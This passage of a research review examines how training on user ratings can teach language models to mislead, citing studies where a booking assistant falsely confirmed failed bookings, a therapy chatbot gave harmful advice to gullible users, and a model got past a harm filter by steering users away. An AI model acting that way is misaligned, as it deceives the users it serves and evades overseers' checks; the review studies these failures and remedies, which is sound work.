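The missing stories also affect the task-specific reward model, which never saw them even while learning from human judgments. The objection to the programming result is milder. The implementation cut off the end of about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

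The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because a reward model without the article imitates people who are too rushed to check a long article for every answer. They also say that popular training software often shortens long inputs, and that they never instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception.

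The critics respond that the paper never mentions the missing stories. They also point out that the team took its human judgments from earlier research in which the judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The reply is partly persuasive, because raters who don't open the source are common enough to be worth imitating. But the human readers in the same experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent. The reply is also less persuasive about the model in training, because someone who asks a chatbot about a document normally lets it read the document.

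The critique does not change the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever caused the models to write them. The programming result is in doubt, but nobody has refuted it. The claim that a standard RLHF process produces this effect does not hold for the reading task, and the 24-point increase cannot be used to estimate the effect of commercial training. Chandna and colleagues consider the underlying risk plausible and note that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products.

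### Reporting a booking that failed

Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier worked on a training experiment about users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a language model rated its messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated and worst-rated conversations became thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, which were used to update the model with KTO before the next round.

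The test most relevant to confident errors used a booking assistant. In one conversation, a user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns a database error. The user doesn't see the call or the error. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to rate the assistant poorly.

Before training, the assistant almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, it learned three ways to avoid bad ratings. It would report that the booking had succeeded, try to talk the user out of the trip or event, or carry on as if it had never tried to book, for example by asking for more details.

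A false confirmation is a confident error that the user cannot check at the time. The assistant's situation closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of hidden error messages, except that here a language model was actually trained. The model learned to lie because users both disliked bad news and couldn't see that the good news was false. If they had rated an honest report of the error as highly as a false confirmation, training would not have favored lying, even when users couldn't check.

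The setting penalized honesty unusually heavily. The booking tool failed every time, so the assistant could never get a good rating by truthfully reporting a successful booking. Users also gave their ratings during the conversation, before anyone was turned away at the theatre. In a similar shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, collecting feedback after a simulated outcome removed much of the incentive to mislead.

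When Williams and colleagues gave the booking model a private space to reason before answering, it stopped making up booking details but still did not mention the error. A model trained only on conversations about risky personal decisions also learned to lie about bookings, which suggests that behaviour learned from flawed ratings in one area can spread to another. Problematic behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated the training with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

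### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Nobody in the booking test could see the error, so every user was equally easy to mislead. In other settings, some people are easier to mislead than others. The researchers studied this with a simulated therapy chatbot whose users described problems such as gambling or drug use. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and the others rewarded sensible advice.

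When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice mainly to them, while continuing to behave well with everyone else. It recognised them from notes about their character, which described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. In another version, the two groups differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to use that instead.

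In another version with equal numbers of both groups, the users' opening messages were identical, so the model had to tell the groups apart by what users wrote next, and it often made mistakes. After training, 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of its conversations with other users were harmful.

This result concerns sycophancy, and the researchers did not test it on factual errors or in the booking task. A model might similarly learn to sound certain with users who never check its answers and to hedge with those who do, if something in the conversation distinguishes them. Overall ratings would then look good, and a developer who tested the model with careful users would miss the problem. A model has less opportunity to learn this from paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

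### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to each round. In the therapy setting, this made little difference to harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

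The researchers also used GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This surprised the researchers, because the filter's input included the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. A filter can recognise a false confirmation fairly easily because it contradicts the record, but a doubtful remark about the weather may be reasonable, and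 many such conversations passed the filter.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Users still gave the highest ratings to the responses closest to what they wanted. A developer who keeps the flawed ratings and adds a filter therefore relies on the filter to detect each new kind of harmful response that earns high ratings.

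### Simulated users and real ones

The simulated users limit what these experiments can establish. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, and they acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic. In most settings, the same small model they were training also simulated the users and rated the answers, so the simulated users may have shared quirks with the assistant that real people lack.

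The feedback was also much cleaner than real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the simulator rated every message, while real users rate very few and click for many reasons. Noisier ratings would probably slow the learning, but the model could still learn the same behaviour if users consistently prefer a false claim of success to an honest report of failure. The Claude ratings analysed by Sharma and colleagues are indirect evidence that some real users do reward misleading conversations.

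Training on real users' ratings would have been costly and, in settings such as drug use, possibly unethical, so Williams and colleagues did not do it. They instead cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in a similar way. The later critique, to which Carroll contributed, makes that evidence weaker than it seemed in 2024.

The Meta experiment by Han and colleagues comes closest to a test with real users, since it trained a model on users' heart reactions and then measured how often users gave new ones. Even a moderate weight on predicted hearts raised that rate by 9.7%, with the largest gains in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the main change was in the model's personality, and the researchers did not measure whether the model made confident errors more often.

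### Newer models and polite customers

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested two newer small models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, that learned continuously from their own work. In one experiment, each model handled 30 airline and retail customer-service conversations a day for 30 simulated days. Every night, it trained on the conversations that a judge had accepted as successful.

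In some runs, the agent was judged by the true result in the company's database. In others, a separate model judged it by how the customer reacted at the end. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database, so they could thank the agent warmly even after it had charged the wrong card or missed part of a request.

The separate model mostly understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the larger model completed before training and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

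| | Airline | Retail | Telecom (not practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true results | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Trained on customers' reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

The two judges differed most clearly on the airline tasks, where all three runs with true results ended at 35%, while those with customers' reactions ended at 6%, 0% and 0%. Retail and telecom scores fell with either judge, so false approval was not the only cause of the decline. With so few runs, the overall difference between the two judges was not statistically significant. The smaller model's airline and retail scores did not change with either judge.

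Feedback from airline customers was especially misleading. Before any training, the separate model detected clear approval after 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of completed ones. In some of these tasks, the agent should have refused the request. Customers may have been happier when it wrongly agreed, although Kongsilp did not test this explanation.

The model in this experiment learned by imitating accepted conversations, many of which were failures. It did not become more persuasive, but in one run it almost stopped completing tasks. Wen and colleagues and Williams and colleagues used methods that search for higher-scoring answers, which gives a model more opportunity to discover convincing falsehoods. Unnoticed errors can therefore make a model more persuasive when it is wrong or worse at completing tasks, depending on how the developer uses the ratings.

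Kongsilp also tested what happens when users know the result but respond politely. In a simulated online shop, a shopper who had received nothing might thank the assistant for trying and leave. One version of the separate model often mistook such thanks for approval. In three of five runs, the shopping assistant was trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, then stopped buying almost entirely and never recovered.

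A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of its five runs did nearly as well as those with true results. But it accepted only about two conversations a day, and by day 60 those four runs had lost most of their gains, even though few of the accepted conversations were failures. Kongsilp could not explain the decline.

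## Trials of ways to get more checking and better ratings

To reduce confident errors among well-rated answers, a developer can try to make users check more, help paid raters find mistakes, or collect ratings later, when errors have had time to show. The developer can also correct the collected data before training. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies one step at a time. In the trials that trained a model, simulated users supplied the ratings, so none tested a remedy on live feedback.

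### Confidence labels and warnings

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. About 95% said they checked answers some of the time but not always, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Someone who checks one answer a month would be counted in the 95%, so the survey can't show how many wrong answers go unchecked. People most often checked by searching online or reading the sources the chatbot gave. Few asked the chatbot how confident it was.

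The researchers also tested *factuality indicators*, on-screen features meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw no indicator. Others saw the chatbot's confidence as a label, a speech bubble or a percentage, or saw icons for its sources, with or without a sentence expressing confidence. The researchers showed both high and low confidence on right and wrong answers.

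Among people who saw a confidence label, right answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. Answers labeled high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence 3.62, so the label affected people's judgments about as much as whether the answer was right. A low-confidence label slightly lowered belief in both right and wrong answers, with no detectably larger effect on wrong ones. Such a label could still help if it appeared mainly on wrong answers, but an overconfident model would give many of its errors a high-confidence label.

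Participants judged a static picture, so the experiment did not measure whether people check answers. In the team's earlier interviews, one user took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, which would make her own check unnecessary. A confidence label could therefore discourage some people from checking.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested how people use advice that carries a warning. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, a third saw highlights on the words where the model's confidence was low, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

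The table shows how often, in percent, people switched to the advice when their first answer differed from it.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlights | Final answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66 | 71 | 52 | 58 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56 | 44 | 38 | 37 |

Highlights reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 points. Switching to right advice also fell by 14 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it did not do so in a second task, where the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the three designs made people's final answers significantly more accurate in either task.

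The disclaimer may also become less effective with use, since Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Withholding the final answer had a more immediate drawback. People in the bean task spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first estimate.

Highlighting can even increase agreement with wrong answers. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, it raised this agreement from 52% to 57%, and agreement with right answers from 83% to 89%. The highlights in both experiments marked words to which the model had given a low probability, but those words aren't necessarily the doubtful claims. A word may get a low probability because another phrasing would be equally good, while a doubtful date such as "1871" gets a high one. Readers may then trust the date because it isn't highlighted.

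Other highlights show which facts from the question an answer used. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers with these highlights. The highlights sped up checking but tended to make students believe the answer. The students recognized 84% of right answers as right but only 55% of wrong answers as wrong.

### Sources and prompts to think first

Links to sources make checking easier, but they can also make an answer look better supported than it is. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources were better at knowing when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some of its errors. This benefit depends on people opening the links, and several users Warren's team interviewed said they might not bother. They preferred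 to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. A dedicated tool also reaches only some users. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of those given an optional verification button clicked it.

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts the habit of accepting advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, concludes from earlier research that forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But it cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions,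 cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment, including the group with plain advice, had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. People who ask a chatbot before forming their own answer may accept more of its errors, so the experiment may understate how often this happens on live services. The researchers also asked participants not to consult other sources, so the experiment tested their reasoning more than their willingness to look things up.

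Warnings can affect ratings as well as checking. All three designs that Bo and colleagues tested made the advice seem less helpful. If the model writes the warnings itself, training on users' ratings could teach it to leave them out. A developer can avoid this by putting the warnings in the interface, where training can't remove them.

### AI critiques and evidence for paid raters

Paid raters have more time than users, and a developer can require them to use a tool. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in answers, mainly computer code. Contractors created training examples by inserting subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and describing each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention. CriticGPT caught substantially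 more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

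The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so comparing it with the 6% overstates how much a critique helps a rater with a typical answer. Some raters may also have deferred to a persuasive critique. But the test used real preference-training data, and it suggests that paid raters had approved some seriously flawed answers that a critic could help find.

However, CriticGPT reported invented bugs much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know what balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training. They considered it too expensive to train a chatbot on the improved ratings, and warned that critic models could introduce consistent biases.

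Raters may accept an AI assistant's verdict without checking it, which would recreate the original problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, raises the possibility that raters given a persuasive explanation will always defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of high-quality human raters.

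Working alone, people were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised that to 80.6%. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

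The researchers then gave people ten kinds of help. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only search results and relevant quotations helped them when the AI was right without misleading them when it was wrong. With this help on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict became harmful. A developer would have to keep testing the assistance on experienced raters. Jain and colleagues measured how accurate the ratings were but did not train a chatbot on them.

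Raters' attitudes to AI also affect how many errors they catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected an AI's labels for tables of emissions data. It reports that people with less favourable views of AI were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. More than half of the participants skipped the survey on attitudes, which makes this comparison less certain. Seeing errors in the first three tables did not make people noticeably more accurate later, so a brief demonstration of the AI's mistakes may not be enough to improve checking.

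### Rating after the consequences

People react strongly to errors once they know about them. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants who had seen a sign of confidence lowered their trust by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when they learned that the answer was wrong. Before that, they had rated right and wrong answers almost the same. *Hindsight feedback* uses this difference by collecting ratings after people have seen what the answer led to.

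Lang and colleagues use G for the true value of an outcome and G_obs for how good it looks to the user. An immediate rating depends on G_obs, which a chatbot can raise by making false promises. A hindsight rating depends much more on G. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait for real outcomes by having a language model simulate them. The simulation can be inaccurate, but it does not treat the chatbot's claims as evidence of what will happen, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

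The researchers tested the idea with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about features that the product list did not show. Some used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and others one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they bought met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

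The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5. The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

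Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was leading many of them into bad purchases. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would not have favored the better chatbot. The hindsight-trained chatbot also did better on public tests of hallucination and sycophancy, even though it was trained only on shopping.

The participants only tested the chatbots, using invented purchases and prepared replies. The ratings used in training came from a language model. On a live service, a developer would have to ask people for a rating days later, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. Simulating outcomes avoids the delay, but then the developer is training on a model's prediction of what users would think.

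Hindsight also doesn't help with an error that has no visible consequence, such as a wrong opening year for the Suez Canal. Sending the user the correct year before asking for a rating would be unnecessary, because a developer who knows the correct year can mark the answer wrong directly.

### Random audits

A developer can pay experts to find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed by looking up the correct answers. In a random audit, experts check a random sample of answers, regardless of how users rated them. This avoids selection bias, as ratings of randomly chosen songs did for Yahoo's radio service.

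In the first worked example, 200 of the 1,000 answers in each style were wrong, but the positivity rate was 90% for the confident style and 78% for the hedged one. If experts check 200 random answers in each style, they should find about 40 errors in each, which gives an estimated error rate of 20% for both styles, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The confident style then no longer appears better.

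The experts must draw this sample from all answers, not only the rated ones. In the example, 10% of users who find an error rate the answer, compared with 3% of everyone else, so wrong answers are more common among rated answers than among all answers. Of the rated answers, 26% of the roughly 32 confident ones and 33% of the roughly 36 hedged ones are wrong. An audit of rated answers alone would overstate both error rates and make the hedged style look less accurate, although the two styles are equally accurate.

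Auditing rated answers still helps find mistaken approval. In the example, an audit would show that 17% of thumbs-ups for confident answers went to wrong answers, compared with 13% for hedged answers. The developer could relabel the answers the experts checked and estimate how many of the other labels were mistaken.

Expert time is the main requirement. OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a code review, and at that rate checking 400 answers would take more than 330 hours. Potts and Sudhof found that a thorough review of one chatbot conversation could require extensive research, and they delegated most of their reviews to two AI models. The models' verdicts differed in only 6% of cases, but two models can make the same mistake, so a developer would still need people to check some of the verdicts.

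AI can also direct experts to likely errors. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested this on questions about medical images, for which GPT-4o had given the right label about 70% of the time. People had time to review about 30% of the labels. They found 85 errors when the labels were chosen at random, and 149 to 170 when AI critics chose them, depending on the critic. After correction, 79% of all labels were right with random selection and 86% to 88% with the critics.

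A developer who wants to repair as many labels as possible should therefore use a critic. But the labels a critic selects have more errors than usual, so they can't be used directly to estimate the overall error rate, and errors the critic misses stay hidden. A smaller random audit would provide that estimate and show what the critic misses.

### Weighting ratings by the chance of detection

An audit can also help correct the ratings that experts have no time to check. In the worked example, users find 40% of hedged errors and 16% of confident ones. To estimate how many thumbs-downs they would have given if they had found every error, the developer can compute

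weighted thumbs-downs = thumbs-downs / chance that users find an error

| | Hedged | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-downs received | 8 | 3.2 |
| Chance that users find an error | 40% | 16% |
| Weighted thumbs-downs | 20 | 20 |
| Thumbs-ups received | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Thumbs-ups on right answers | 24 | 24 |
| Original positivity rate | 78% | 90% |
| After weighting thumbs-downs | 58% | 59% |
| After also removing mistaken thumbs-ups | 55% | 55% |

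Weighting the thumbs-downs reduces the gap from 12 points to about 1. The remaining gap comes from thumbs-ups given to wrong answers. If the developer also removes the 13% and 17% of thumbs-ups that the audit of rated answers found to be mistaken, the gap closes.

The developer can't see how many users noticed an error and kept quiet, but can compare the styles without this number. The random audit gives an estimate of 200 errors in each style, so 4% of hedged errors and 1.6% of confident errors received a thumbs-down. Each thumbs-down on a confident answer should therefore count two and a half times as much as one on a hedged answer.

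This correction is a calculation on invented data, not a trial on live feedback, and it becomes unreliable when users find almost no errors. If they found 1% of the confident errors, 1,000 confident answers would receive an average of 0.2 thumbs-downs. About four in five batches of 1,000 would receive none, and in the others each thumbs-down would count as 100. The correction can't account for kinds of error that users never find, because those errors produce no thumbs-downs to weight.

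The correction can also give the right total but divide the penalties wrongly between subjects. Suppose half of the confident errors concern familiar subjects, where users find 31%, and half concern obscure ones, where they find 1%. The average is still 16% and the weighted total still 20, but 19.4 of the 20 weighted thumbs-downs fall on familiar subjects. Training would mostly discourage the errors that users already catch. Separate weights for each subject would fix this in principle, but the weights for obscure subjects would be so large that a few clicks could decide the result.

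The weights also go out of date as the model changes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after. Weights calculated before the training would have been too small afterward, so a developer would have to repeat the audit for each new model. Accidental clicks are also a problem, because a mistaken thumbs-down on a right answer gets the same large weight as a justified one.

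### Filtering users' reactions

Instead of weighting ratings, a developer can use fewer of them. Meta, for example, uses predicted thumbs-ups only to rank candidate replies. Fein and colleagues adjusted how a reward model treats hedges, which leaves wrong labels in the data. A filter instead tries to remove unreliable labels before the model learns from them.

Kongsilp's filter for a shopping assistant reads the user's request and reaction but not the assistant's work. The final version looks for a clear verdict on the result, so the assistant learns nothing from silence, sarcasm or thanks for trying.

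The experiments suggest the effort is worthwhile when a model learns from few examples. In 20 runs with three versions of the filter, seven assistants learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of them finished with scores of 3 or less out of 100. Only one of the other thirteen finished below 28, and it had never learned from anything. The assistants were very small models that often had only a handful of examples on the first night, so a single mistake mattered far more than it would in a large data set.

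A stricter filter also discards good examples. The version that first looked for a clear verdict recognised 59% of plain acceptances as approval, compared with 70% for the previous version. In use, the assistants that did not collapse learned from only 10% to 13% of their successful attempts. Using a larger model does not necessarily prevent misclassification. The larger model that labelled the filter's training data classified about half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, even though it had generated them itself.

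Most of the conversations the filter accepted in the customer-service test were failures, because even a filter that interprets every reaction correctly can't make up for what users are unable to see. Kongsilp concludes that a model should learn from a user's verdict only where the user could check the result. Kongsilp also proposes learning from later actions such as returns and cancellations, which would combine filtering with hindsight, but has not tested this.

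For factual answers, a developer could go further and keep only ratings from users who did check, for example by opening a source. Suppose that, within each style in the first worked example, users check right and wrong answers equally often. Among those who check, the positivity rate is then 61% for both styles, so the confident style loses its advantage. The developer would lose about 42% of the ratings for hedged answers and 74% of those for confident ones.

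This filter is also untested on live feedback, and it would miss checks that people make in another app or from memory. It works in the example because a check is equally likely to find an error in either style. If confident errors also come with more convincing false evidence, people who check will approve more of them, and the confident style will regain some of its advantage.
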